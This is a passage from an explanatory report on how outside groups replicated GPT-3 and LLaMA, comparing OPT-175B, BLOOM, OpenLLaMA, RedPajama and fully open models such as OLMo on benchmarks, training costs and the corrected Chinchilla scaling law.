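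The MultiRC result may be partly an artefact of the test. When Meta's researchers tested GPT-3 on the same questions through OpenAI's API, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published score. They left MultiRC and WiC out of their averages because one seemed to favour GPT-3 and the other OPT. This left the 14 tasks on which OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate. For prompts with worked examples, they describe the average performance as similar to GPT-3's in the text, but write in a graph caption that OPT "lags behind".

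The two models differed more in how they handled offensive language. The GPT-3 paper had no scores for these tests, so Meta ran them on GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface. When given a few worked examples and asked for yes-or-no answers, OPT-175B scored 0.759 at recognising racist and sexist statements and GPT-3 scored 0.354, on a scale where 1 is perfect. OPT-175B also produced more toxic text and had a slightly stronger preference for stereotyped sentences (69.5 to 67.2). Zhang and colleagues suspect that unmoderated Reddit discussions in OPT-175B's training text explain much of this. They also suggest that OpenAI may have added safety controls to its interface, in which case Meta tested a slightly different GPT-3 from the one OpenAI described in 2020.

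### Stanford's tests

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) published the most thorough independent comparison, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 main tasks, including answering questions, summarising news and detecting toxic comments. They measured accuracy and six other qualities, such as robustness to typing errors. They gave each model the same prompts, normally with five worked examples, and ran every test with three different sets of examples. Before HELM, the average model had published results on only 18% of these tasks.

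HELM includes two large versions of GPT-3: davinci, the original model with 175 billion weights, and text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. On a set of artificial reasoning problems written in ordinary language, text-davinci-002 got 65.1% right. OPT-175B got 29.4%, the second-best score among models not specialised in programming and higher than the original davinci's. Comparing OPT-175B only with text-davinci-002 would therefore have made the replication look like a bad failure.

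Liang and colleagues rank the models on HELM by win rate, the share of head-to-head task comparisons that a model wins. The later GPT-3 won more than 90% of its comparisons for accuracy. OPT-175B, BLOOM and the original davinci were all among the ten most accurate models, and only those ten won clearly more than half of their comparisons. OPT-175B was the most accurate of the models whose weights outsiders could get, and BLOOM was near the bottom of the ten. Le Scao and colleagues conclude from the same results that BLOOM was roughly level with the original davinci and behind OPT. OPT-175B therefore did better on HELM than the original davinci, the model it was meant to match.

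The models' order changes from task to task. At detecting toxic comments, where random guessing scores 50%, BLOOM scored about 61%, OPT-175B about 50% and davinci no more than 53%. OPT-175B and BLOOM were among the five best models at predicting ordinary text, and davinci was not. But OPT had trained on parts of the Pile, one of the three text collections used in that test, which weakens this evidence. Liang and colleagues also found that how well a model predicted the Pile was a poor guide to its accuracy on the main tasks.

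HELM's main tasks are all in English, so they leave much of what BigScience was trying to build untested. Le Scao and colleagues found that BLOOM did better than OPT-175B on a test of summarising how-to articles in nine languages.

Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu.AI trained a third model of similar size, GLM-130B, on English and Chinese. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports the model's results on 112 language tasks. Ben Cottier, in the study for Rethink Priorities, judged it similar to GPT-3 but not a replica, and probably better. On HELM, it ranks below OPT-175B for accuracy but above it for robustness. That ranking leaves out some tasks, such as HellaSwag, because the researchers could not get the necessary probabilities from GLM-130B.

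### Why one model gets different scores

The worked examples in a prompt can greatly change a score. On questions about a Wikipedia passage, the original davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with HELM's three sets of examples. HELM uses the same examples for every question in a run, so one unlucky set affects the whole score. Brown and colleagues had drawn new examples for each question when they tested GPT-3, which averages out the effect of any one set.

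The number of examples also matters. Most models improved with one example instead of none, but more examples didn't help consistently. OPT-175B was the exception, improving with each increase on three of the four tasks in this experiment. Formatting can matter even more. One format change on the same passage questions cut BLOOM's accuracy from about 60% to 8.5%, though a model from Anthropic scored 67.3% with the new format.

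Testers can also score multiple-choice answers in several ways. On HellaSwag, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when HELM counted the ending to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. When HELM adjusted for how probable each ending was on its own, the score fell to 54.8%. When it listed the endings as in a school exam and asked for a letter, the score was 30.2%, not much better than guessing. No method is best for every model. On another test, the exam format gave OPT-175B its lowest score and Anthropic's model its highest. The two models were within three points under one method and almost 40 points apart under another.

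Hugging Face ran into this problem in 2023 with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. LLaMA, a newer family of models from Meta, was scoring much lower on Hugging Face's public ranking than in Meta's paper. To find out why, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that run MMLU. Their prompts differed only slightly, for example in whether the word "Choices" came before the answers, but they marked the answers differently:

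- The test's original program compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. The model gets the point if the right letter is the most probable of the four, even if it would actually have written some other word.
- HELM's program looks at what the model would write next, and gives the point only if that is the right letter.
- EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, in its January 2023 version, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it.

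The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | Original program | HELM | Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

A perfect copy of LLaMA 65B, tested with the Harness, would have seemed to fall almost 15 points short of the score LLaMA 65B got with the original program. Falcon 40B also scored higher than LLaMA 65B with the Harness, but well below it with the other two programs. Volunteers later changed the Harness to match the original program. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still found problems that made published MMLU scores hard to compare, and released every prompt and answer behind its own scores.

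Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training text, can also raise a score. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports signs of it in some newer models. Liang and colleagues list the cases that developers had disclosed, but they could not check most models because the training text was not public. Contamination may have raised GPT-3's scores too, because OpenAI's filter for removing test passages had failed on long documents.

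Meta's researchers suspected contamination when OPT-175B did surprisingly well on a test of casual conversation. They searched their training text for the test's first conversation and didn't find it. They then tried a second set of conversations that the test's makers had never released. The model's perplexity was 10.7 on this set and 10.8 on the public one, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

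### Possible causes of the shortfalls

OPT-175B and BLOOM both differ from GPT-3 in several ways at once, so their final scores can't show which differences mattered. The best evidence is about the extra rescaling step that BigScience added after BLOOM's embedding to keep training stable. BigScience found that this step made models with 1.3 billion weights worse at tasks without worked examples. It used the step anyway, because a failed run would have been much worse. Le Scao and colleagues now think the switch to bfloat16 may have made the step unnecessary. How much the step affected BLOOM is uncertain, since other researchers have found that models with more than about 6.7 billion weights behave differently internally from smaller ones.

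BLOOM's training on many languages may explain its lower ranking in English, but the evidence conflicts. Le Scao and colleagues compared it with OPT-175B on part of SuperGLUE, a set of English reading and reasoning tasks. Given one worked example, BLOOM was ahead on four tasks and level on the rest, and they concluded that multilingual training had not hurt its performance. But on most of these tasks both models' average scores were close to guessing, so small leads mean little. In HELM, OPT-175B ranked ahead of BLOOM. Neither comparison isolates the effect of language, because the two models also differ in design and in the English text they were trained on.

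If OPT-175B was trained on about as many tokens as GPT-3, the number of tokens can't explain much of its shortfall. It may have learned less from them because more were repeats, but Meta didn't test this. Meta also didn't test whether the Reddit discussions caused the differences in offensive language, which would have required training another model without them.

The instability and interruptions in Meta's training run could also have made OPT-175B worse. Zhang and colleagues write that they could not test the effect of each change they made during the run without using far more computing power. BLOOM's run was much smoother, but BLOOM still ranked lower than OPT-175B in English, so a stable run was not enough to produce the better model.

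### Whether OPT-175B came within 2%

OPT-175B narrowly meets Cottier's 2% standard for replication on Meta's 14-task average. Its results were weaker on some of those tasks, such as ARC Challenge, and the average leaves out MultiRC. Cottier also requires an identical architecture, so under a strict reading, Meta's change of activation function would disqualify OPT-175B.

A 2% difference is also smaller than these tests can reliably measure. In HELM, changing the examples in the prompt typically moved a score by less than three percentage points for most models, but by more for four models, including the original davinci. Averaging over 14 tasks removes some of that noise, and Meta's main comparison used no examples. But averaging doesn't remove differences between Meta's test procedure and OpenAI's, which were large enough on MultiRC that Meta could not reproduce GPT-3's score.

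The evidence supports Meta's looser description of OPT-175B as "comparable to GPT-3", especially since HELM ranked OPT-175B higher. But the evidence can't show whether the true gap in accuracy was 1%, 2% or 4%. The 23-month lag depends on the size of that gap, because OPT-175B would have failed a 1% threshold.

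## How much of the delay was the cost of computing power

The cost of computing power explains much of why volunteers and universities could not copy GPT-3, but little of Meta's 23-month delay. Meta could have paid for the chips long before it started. EleutherAI's volunteers used their borrowed chips about as efficiently as a leading laboratory would, but they could not have afforded enough to copy GPT-3.

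### What the two models cost

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated what OpenAI spent on GPT-3 and Meta spent on OPT-175B, with 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
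| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Better chips account for much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia V100s, which can do at most 125 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Meta used the next generation, A100s, which can do 312 trillion. By 2022 Google's cloud service rented out both at similar prices. Cottier estimated that the A100 was up to six times as efficient, partly because it has up to 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with the V100's 32, so the model fits on fewer than half as many chips. This estimate probably overstates the chip's own contribution, because a cluster with twice as many chips can also do twice as much arithmetic per second.

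Meta also used its chips more efficiently. Reported utilization, the share of a chip's top speed that a program achieves, was 47% for OPT-175B and 21% for GPT-3. Together, the faster chips and higher utilization would cut the chip-hours needed by a factor of about 5.6. Cottier warns that laboratories may measure utilization differently.

Cottier, now at Epoch AI, later published a much lower estimate for GPT-3 with Rahman and other colleagues. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at $4 million, a twelfth of the earlier $49 million. The paper starts from the chips' purchase price and counts only the value they lost while the project used them, at about 28% a year. Cottier's earlier estimate used rental prices, which give costs about twice as high on average, so the change of method explains only part of the gap, and the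 rest shows how uncertain these figures are.

OPT-175B's cost is better documented, because Meta's logbook gives a price of $2,500 an hour. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 793.5 hours to get $1.98 million. But 793.5 hours is 33 days, the length Meta had planned for a run without interruptions. At the same hourly price, the 54 days the run seems to have taken would have cost about $3.2 million.

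A group that cannot rent a large cluster has to buy one, which costs far more. Cottier and colleagues price an A100 at $15,000 in 2020, and add 66% for the rest of the server and 23% for the network between servers. On that basis, Meta's 1,024 chips would have cost about $31 million. The owner could reuse the hardware for other models, but would have to raise the money first.

The two studies also differ on how much of the cost went to staff. In 2022 Cottier estimated that an average project to build a model like GPT-3 spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries (90% range: 3 to 81). In the 2024 study, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost for four models, including GPT-3 and OPT-175B. That range includes the value of company shares given to staff, and without them it is 19% to 33%. Neither study's figure measures how hard it was to find people with the right experience.

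### Why Meta started late

Meta's engineers began work on OPT-175B around October 2021, 16 or 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. They finished training it in early January 2022, and Meta published it four months later. More than two-thirds of the 23-month lag had passed before the project began.

Waiting for better chips can't explain much of the delay, because the A100 went on sale in May 2020, the same month OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. The chip shortage in 2021 may have held Meta up for a while, but the company could easily afford a $6 million project.

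Google is a similar case. Cottier estimates that it took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with the much larger PaLM. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but that it was unclear whether such a model would have been a priority. DeepMind moved faster, but it was already scaling up its language models when the GPT-3 paper came out. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on DeepMind's Gopher model, said that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

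### How skill reduces the bill

Cottier calculated how far skill could make up for a group's small budget. The calculation starts with the cost of training GPT-3 on A100s if every chip always ran at top speed. GPT-3 took 314 million petaFLOP to train, where a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations. Google charged roughly $2.90 per chip-hour, or about $0.0026 per petaFLOP at top speed, which brings the total to about $816,000.

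Real projects differ from this ideal in three ways:

- *U* is utilization. A team that keeps its chips at half speed needs twice as many chip-hours.
- *K* is the project's total computing divided by that of the final run. It is 2 if experiments and failed runs use as much as the final run does.
- *D* is the share of the list price that the team pays. Cottier assumes 0.3 for a laboratory that owns its chips and 0.63 for a team that commits to renting them for a year.

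A project with training compute *Q*, list price *C* and budget *B* can afford the model if *B* is at least *Q* × *C* × *K* × *D* / *U*. Rearranging this puts everything that depends on the team on one side:

U / (K × D) ≥ F, where F = Q × C / B

Cottier calls *F* the talent factor. A budget of $1 million requires 0.82, and one of $10 million requires only 0.082.

| Budget | Talent factor needed | Example that reaches it | Who could do it, according to Cottier |
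|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 0.5 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.83 | Only the top AI laboratories |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 0.4 / (4 × 0.35) = 0.29 | A start-up with at least $10 million in capital and four engineers who have each spent a year training models with billions of weights |
| $10 million | 0.082 | 0.3 / (5 × 0.63) = 0.095 | Four people with two years' full-time experience between them |

These are rough guesses. Cottier is 70% confident in them, allowing for budgets that are off by a factor of two. In the study's summary, the budget that only the top three to seven laboratories could manage on is $2 million, with a 90% range of $0.5 million to $5 million. The formula also treats *D* as a form of talent, although a low price mostly reflects a company's wealth.

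EleutherAI's record suggests that separating price from efficiency makes a difference. Its chips ran at about 37.5% of top speed when it trained GPT-NeoX-20B, and the final run took two-thirds of the project's computing, so *K*, the ratio of total computing to the final run's, was 1.5. Leaving out price, its score is 0.375 / 1.5 = 0.25, the same as that of the top laboratory in the table (0.5 / 2). If the volunteers had been as efficient with a model of GPT-3's size, the computing would have cost about $3.3 million at list price, or $2.1 million with a one-year commitment.

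EleutherAI would probably have found a model with 175 billion weights harder to train efficiently. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the group had learned a lot from its smaller models and "probably got a bit lucky" given how little testing it had done. Even so, EleutherAI is the best evidence that lack of money, more than lack of skill, kept small groups from replicating GPT-3.

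### The Chinchilla scaling law

Groups could also have saved money by training a smaller model on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing between the two. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to the loss each one reached:

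L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is from training on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

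For GPT-3's 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. Most of the avoidable loss, 0.25, comes from the shortage of text, so GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. To test the idea, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computing as it had used for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3.

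Cottier used the formula to find the cheapest model with the same predicted loss as GPT-3. It would have 15 billion weights, train on 1.17 trillion tokens and need 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's total. The final run would cost about $290,000 on a developer's own chips or $960,000 on rented ones. Cottier acknowledges that equal loss does not guarantee equal scores on particular tasks.

However, DeepMind's published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the raw results, so they recovered them from a graph in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's size and training compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of the dots. DeepMind's constants did not match the data, and its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training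 runs.

They found two causes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors of the different runs instead of adding them up. The DeepMind researchers confirmed this. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

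Cottier's calculation gives a much smaller saving with these constants:

| Constants | Cheapest model with GPT-3's predicted loss | Share of GPT-3's computing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as published | 15 billion weights, 1.17 trillion tokens | 33% |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 20 billion weights, 1.06 trillion tokens | 42% |
| Corrected | 41 billion weights, 780 billion tokens | 61% |

The corrected figure raises Cottier's estimated costs to about $530,000 on a developer's own chips and $1.75 million on rented ones. It also fits better with the rest of DeepMind's paper, in which two other methods give about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The corrected constants give 19 for this model, compared with 78 in Cottier's version. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the ratio of 20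 holds up despite ambiguities of as much as 15% in the model sizes in DeepMind's paper.

The 61% is only an estimate. The constants describe loss on DeepMind's text, which differs from OpenAI's. The largest runs in one of DeepMind's main sets of experiments also used only about a hundredth of the computing power GPT-3 did. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as it is extrapolated to larger runs.

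The correction also weakens Cottier's conclusion that a group like EleutherAI could now match GPT-3 if it collected enough text. Cottier thought so because the 15-billion-weight model would be smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. A model with 41 billion weights would be twice the size of GPT-NeoX-20B and take two to three times as much computing. The post also wrongly describes GPT-NeoX-20B's training compute, which it gives as 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, as roughly three times GPT-3's. That figure is about a third of GPT-3's, and the usual rule gives even less, 18%.

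This saving came too late to affect the 23-month lag, because DeepMind published its scaling law in March 2022, two months after Meta had finished training OPT-175B.

### Expertise, publicity and tools

Cottier ranks access to computing power as the biggest obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering, with data well behind. Cottier estimates that producing GPT-3's unprocessed training text cost about $660,000, and that a typical project spent 31 times as much on computing.

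The main evidence for this ranking is which groups succeeded. Cottier is 85% confident that in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, every publicly known model of this kind came from a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one. But such companies also employ most of the experienced engineers, so we can't tell from this pattern whether the other groups lacked money or experienced engineers.

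Cottier also ranks the factors that sped things up:

1. **Publicity about GPT-3.** Interest surged when people began posting examples of its abilities on Twitter, after OpenAI had opened access through its programming interface. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 appeared about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected (90% range: 5 to 17 months).
2. **Sponsored computing.** CoreWeave lent chips to EleutherAI partly to test its own hardware and learn what customers training large models would need. French research agencies gave BigScience computing time worth about €3 million for BLOOM.
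3. **Open software for large training runs.** OpenAI never released the code that split GPT-3 across its chips. In April 2021 Nvidia engineers described how to combine several ways of splitting a model, and the public Megatron-LM software put their methods into practice. Meta, EleutherAI, BigScience and AI21 Labs all used it.

Megatron-LM reduced the need for expertise much more than the need for money. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, found Megatron-LM frustrating to extend but "really fast". Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped copy GPT-2 as a student, said that with the Megatron code and enough money, a high-school student could train such a model. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI by two months. Publishing a model's hyperparameters saves other groups time, and Cottier estimates that knowing all of them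 also saves 8% of the computing cost of replicating the model, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%.

The order of factors in these lists depends on whose delay they explain. Publicity matters most for a company that already owns the chips, while sponsorship matters most for a group that doesn't.

### Doubts about the comparison

Cottier later became less sure that OPT-175B was a successful replication. In January 2023, after readers objected, he added a note to the study saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were "very likely" significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. If so, $6 million was the price of a weaker model, and Meta may have lacked some knowledge that it couldn't buy. OPT-175B ranked above the original GPT-3 in Stanford's tests, which is evidence against the note, but the tests covered a limited set of tasks.

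Another reader asked why image generators had spread so much faster. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. By August anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a model with similar abilities from developers with far less money. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion took about 5 × 10²² FLOP to train, a sixth of GPT-3's total, and that its developers used A100s. If A100s were six times as efficient as the V100s used for GPT-3, Stable Diffusion would have been about 36 times cheaper to train. A third reader cited estimates of $5 million for GPT-3 and $300,000 for Stable Diffusion, a ratio of about 17.

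Either ratio supports the view that cost held back copies of GPT-3. But the same reader pointed out that GPT-3 is also harder to engineer, because developers have to split its weights across many chips. Stable Diffusion is small enough to avoid most of that work, so its quick spread is also consistent with engineering skill being the main obstacle.

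## Retraining LLaMA and building fully open models

In February 2023, about 33 months after the GPT-3 paper, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests. Other groups then set out to copy LLaMA, and two released 7-billion-parameter models within four months.

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. On seven tests of common sense, it was ahead on five and slightly behind on two. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, it took about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, a quarter of GPT-3's total. Because small models are cheaper to run, Meta had trained a small one on far more text than was used for GPT-3, and more than DeepMind's scaling law recommended for a model that size.

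LLaMA did not meet Ben Cottier's definition of a replication of GPT-3 because it differed in design and size. It outperformed the original 2020 GPT-3, but on MMLU the largest LLaMA scored 63.4%, compared with 77.4% for a later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002.

### What Meta disclosed and what leaked

Touvron and colleagues used only publicly available text and listed its seven sources and the percentage of text from each. They also gave the dimensions of each network, the learning rates, the batch size and the optimizer's settings. Meta did not release the text or the software that prepared it. The team estimates that it used 2,048 A100 chips for about five months, but the four final training runs account for less than a third of that time. The paper describes very little of what the team learned in the remaining time.

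Meta offered the weights under a noncommercial licence and said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would consider researchers' applications case by case. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak. Anyone could then download a model clearly better than GPT-3, though its licence still ruled out commercial use.

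### Rebuilding the training text

The first step towards a copy was RedPajama, a project that the American cloud-computing company Together led with several universities. Together's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) explains that LLaMA was a good first target partly because its weights were available for comparison. Connor Leahy lacked that advantage when he tried to copy the full-size GPT-2.

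RedPajama released its version of LLaMA's training text on 17 April 2023, 52 days after Meta announced the model. The table compares the size of each source in billions of tokens. The LLaMA figures are calculated from its paper, which gives each source's share of the 1.4 trillion training tokens and the number of passes made through it. For example, Wikipedia supplied 4.5% of the tokens, or 63 billion, over 2.45 passes, so Wikipedia itself contained about 26 billion.

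| Source | LLaMA | RedPajama | What the builders could not learn from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 853 | 878 | Which five snapshots of the web; how the quality filter worked and where it drew the line |
| C4 (web pages that another group had already cleaned) | 198 | 175 | |
| GitHub (program code) | 98 | 59 | The rules for removing poor files |
| Scientific papers | 33 | 28 | |
| Books | 28 | 26 | How Meta detected near-duplicates |
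| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 27 | 20 | |
| Wikipedia | 26 | 24 | Which of several monthly copies |

The two groups may have counted tokens differently, so small differences mean little. Program code is the clearest mismatch.

The quality filter for Common Crawl matters most because two-thirds of LLaMA's training data came from that source. Meta had trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe building their own. They collected 38 million links from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages and trained a simple classifier based only on which words a page contains. They then dropped every page that scored below 0.25, because this left about as much text as Meta had reported. Matching that amount is a weak check, since two filters can keep the same amount of text but choose different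 pages.

Some differences involved details that the paper did give. Touvron and colleagues write that their five snapshots dated from 2017 to 2020, but the RedPajama team took one from each year from 2019 to 2023, so at least three of its five are too recent.

### The retrained models

Two groups trained models on this text. Together and its partners used 3,072 older V100 chips on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, researchers at Berkeley, trained OpenLLaMA on Google's TPUs. Google and Stability AI donated some of the computing.

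| Model | Released | Days after LLaMA | Architecture | Average score | LLaMA of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 6 June 2023 | 102 | Pythia's | 43.1 (HELM) | 47.2 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 7 June 2023 | 103 | LLaMA's | 55 (Evaluation Harness) | 55 |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 15 June 2023 | 111 | LLaMA's | 57 (Evaluation Harness) | 57 |
| OpenLLaMA 7Bv2 | 7 July 2023 | 133 | LLaMA's | 56 (Evaluation Harness) | 55 |

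OpenLLaMA also came in a version with 3 billion weights, which averaged 53. LLaMA had no model of that size.

OpenLLaMA 7B and 13B are successful replications by Cottier's standard, with lags of about three and a half months. In OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* (2023), Geng and Liu say they followed the LLaMA paper's settings exactly and changed only the training text. They report 21 measures, but MMLU isn't one of them. They also removed two tests on which OpenLLaMA did suspiciously well, in case its training text contained the questions.

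Geng and Liu used the paper's settings but still made mistakes with the tokenizer. In May, users found that it removed line breaks, so the pair retrained it and restarted model training. The final tokenizer still merged consecutive spaces into one, which made the first models useless for writing code.

RedPajama-INCITE-7B fails Cottier's standard on both score and architecture. Together used the architecture of Pythia, a family of models from EleutherAI, to compare its new training data directly with the Pile. It had also planned to train a model with LLaMA's architecture.

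Weber and colleagues suspect that the V100 chips and differences in the text held the model back. The chips don't support bfloat16, so the team had to use FP16, the number format that had caused problems for Meta and BigScience. To keep the run stable, the team lowered the learning rate to 0.00012, compared with 0.0003 for LLaMA-7B.

To help explain why the model trails LLaMA, Together's *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023) says that it does so only on tests that compare the probabilities of given answers, and that it does about as well as LLaMA when it has to write an answer. The detailed scores only partly support this. Four tests that compare probabilities account for about 60% of the gap, but LLaMA also leads on ten of the other twelve tests, and its average lead across all twelve is about two points.

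A comparison with OpenLLaMA is more informative, because OpenLLaMA was trained on the same text as RedPajama-INCITE but with LLaMA's learning rate. On the six Evaluation Harness tests that both groups reported, LLaMA-7B averages 67.2%, OpenLLaMA 66.2% and RedPajama-INCITE 65.2%. If these small differences are real, the training text explains about half of the gap between LLaMA-7B and RedPajama-INCITE, and the settings, chips and architecture explain the rest.

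Geng and Liu soon abandoned LLaMA's mixture of text. They trained their v2 model on web pages from RefinedWeb, a newer public collection, and program code from another public dataset, and it scored slightly higher than LLaMA-7B. Weber and colleagues later found a similar pattern in small test models, which averaged 37.9% when trained on RefinedWeb and 35.6% when trained on RedPajama's copy of LLaMA's web text. By the summer of 2023, a group that wanted a good model had little reason to work out exactly which pages Meta had used.

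### Why few groups rebuilt LLaMA

Most developers adapted LLaMA's weights instead of retraining the model. Adapting a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train one. Within two months of LLaMA's release, Willison noted how many projects had built on it despite the licence. The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023) describes a rapid increase in chatbots after the leak, including Alpaca and Vicuna.

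The main remaining reason to retrain LLaMA was legal. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out that people with bad intentions would use the leaked copy while careful researchers obeyed the licence. RedPajama-INCITE and OpenLLaMA both had licences that allowed commercial use. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 on terms that let most companies use it commercially, which removed much of the legal reason for retraining.

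The shortage of replications after 2023 is only weak evidence that the later models were hard to copy. Nathan Lambert, who works on the OLMo models, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that researchers in the United States and China used Llama for their work while it was the best open model. They have since moved to Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers who choose models this way want to start from the best one available, so they have little use for a copy of last year's model.

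The compute required may also have mattered. LLaMA-7B took about 82,000 chip-hours to train and LLaMA-65B took just over a million, more than Meta had needed for OPT-175B. Neither Together nor the Berkeley pair copied the two largest models. Their success shows that outsiders could quickly replicate a small model from a good description, but not whether they could have replicated the largest one.

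### Fully open models

Researchers who have only a model's weights can't change its training text and see the effect, so some groups have built fully open models. The best-known series is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), an American non-profit. The table pairs each model with the open-weight model of similar size that it roughly matched.

| Fully open model | Released | Roughly matched | Lag |
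|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | February 2024 | Llama 2 7B (July 2023) | 6–7 months |
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | 8–9 months |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Scored below Gemma 2 27B | More than 14 months |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | Qwen 3 32B (April 2025) | 7–8 months |

These lags are measured against models of similar size, not against the best closed models, which were well ahead of all of them. They also depend on a loose standard for what counts as a match. For example, AI2's *OLMo* reports that the first model was on par with Llama 2 on many tasks but slightly behind on MMLU.

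The other three comparisons use scores from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Over 16 tests, OLMo 2 averages 39 and Google's Gemma 2 averages 41, but OLMo 2 is 18 points worse at programming and 16 points better at following instructions. Olmo 3.1 averages 76 and Qwen 3 averages 75, but Qwen leads by about a point if IFBench is excluded, a test of following instructions on which Olmo scored 68 and Qwen 37. Qwen's developers used about six times as much training text as Olmo's.

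AI2 chose these tests, and they may be unfair to Apertus. Swiss public institutions built it to cover very many languages, so tests mostly in English leave out much of what it was built to do. Apertus beat Gemma 2 on only two of the 16 tests. K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion weights from the research group LLM360, came within about three points of Olmo 3.1. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3, before any training to reason or follow instructions, outperforms Apertus, K2-V2 and Marin, a fully open model from Stanford University.

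In principle, any outside group could now retrain Olmo 3 without guessing at anything, but it would need a lot of money. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-weight model in about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure includes little of the cost of developing the training recipe. The group would also get a model much like the one it could already download for free.

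Reusing released data and code makes more sense. By June 2023, developers had trained more than 100 models on RedPajama's text. AI2 included some of it in OLMo's training data, and Weber and colleagues later used OLMo's training code for their own experiments.

Another option is to train a much smaller model. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waterloo in Canada trained a family of small models from scratch to sort search results by relevance. Most of the experiments used at most a handful of chips. The models were competitive with similar models other researchers had built from open weights.

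Lin and colleagues also define full openness strictly. They diagram a model's history, using points for datasets and weights and arrows for the computations that turn one into another. A model qualifies only if everything upstream of it is public and non-proprietary. They acknowledge that the tracing has to stop somewhere, so they accept widely used public datasets as starting points without asking how their makers produced them.

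Such a dataset can also change after a model is trained on it. RedPajama originally included Books3, a collection of books also used to train LLaMA, but the team later removed it because of copyright problems. Anyone retraining OpenLLaMA on today's RedPajama would probably be missing some of the books that Geng and Liu used.

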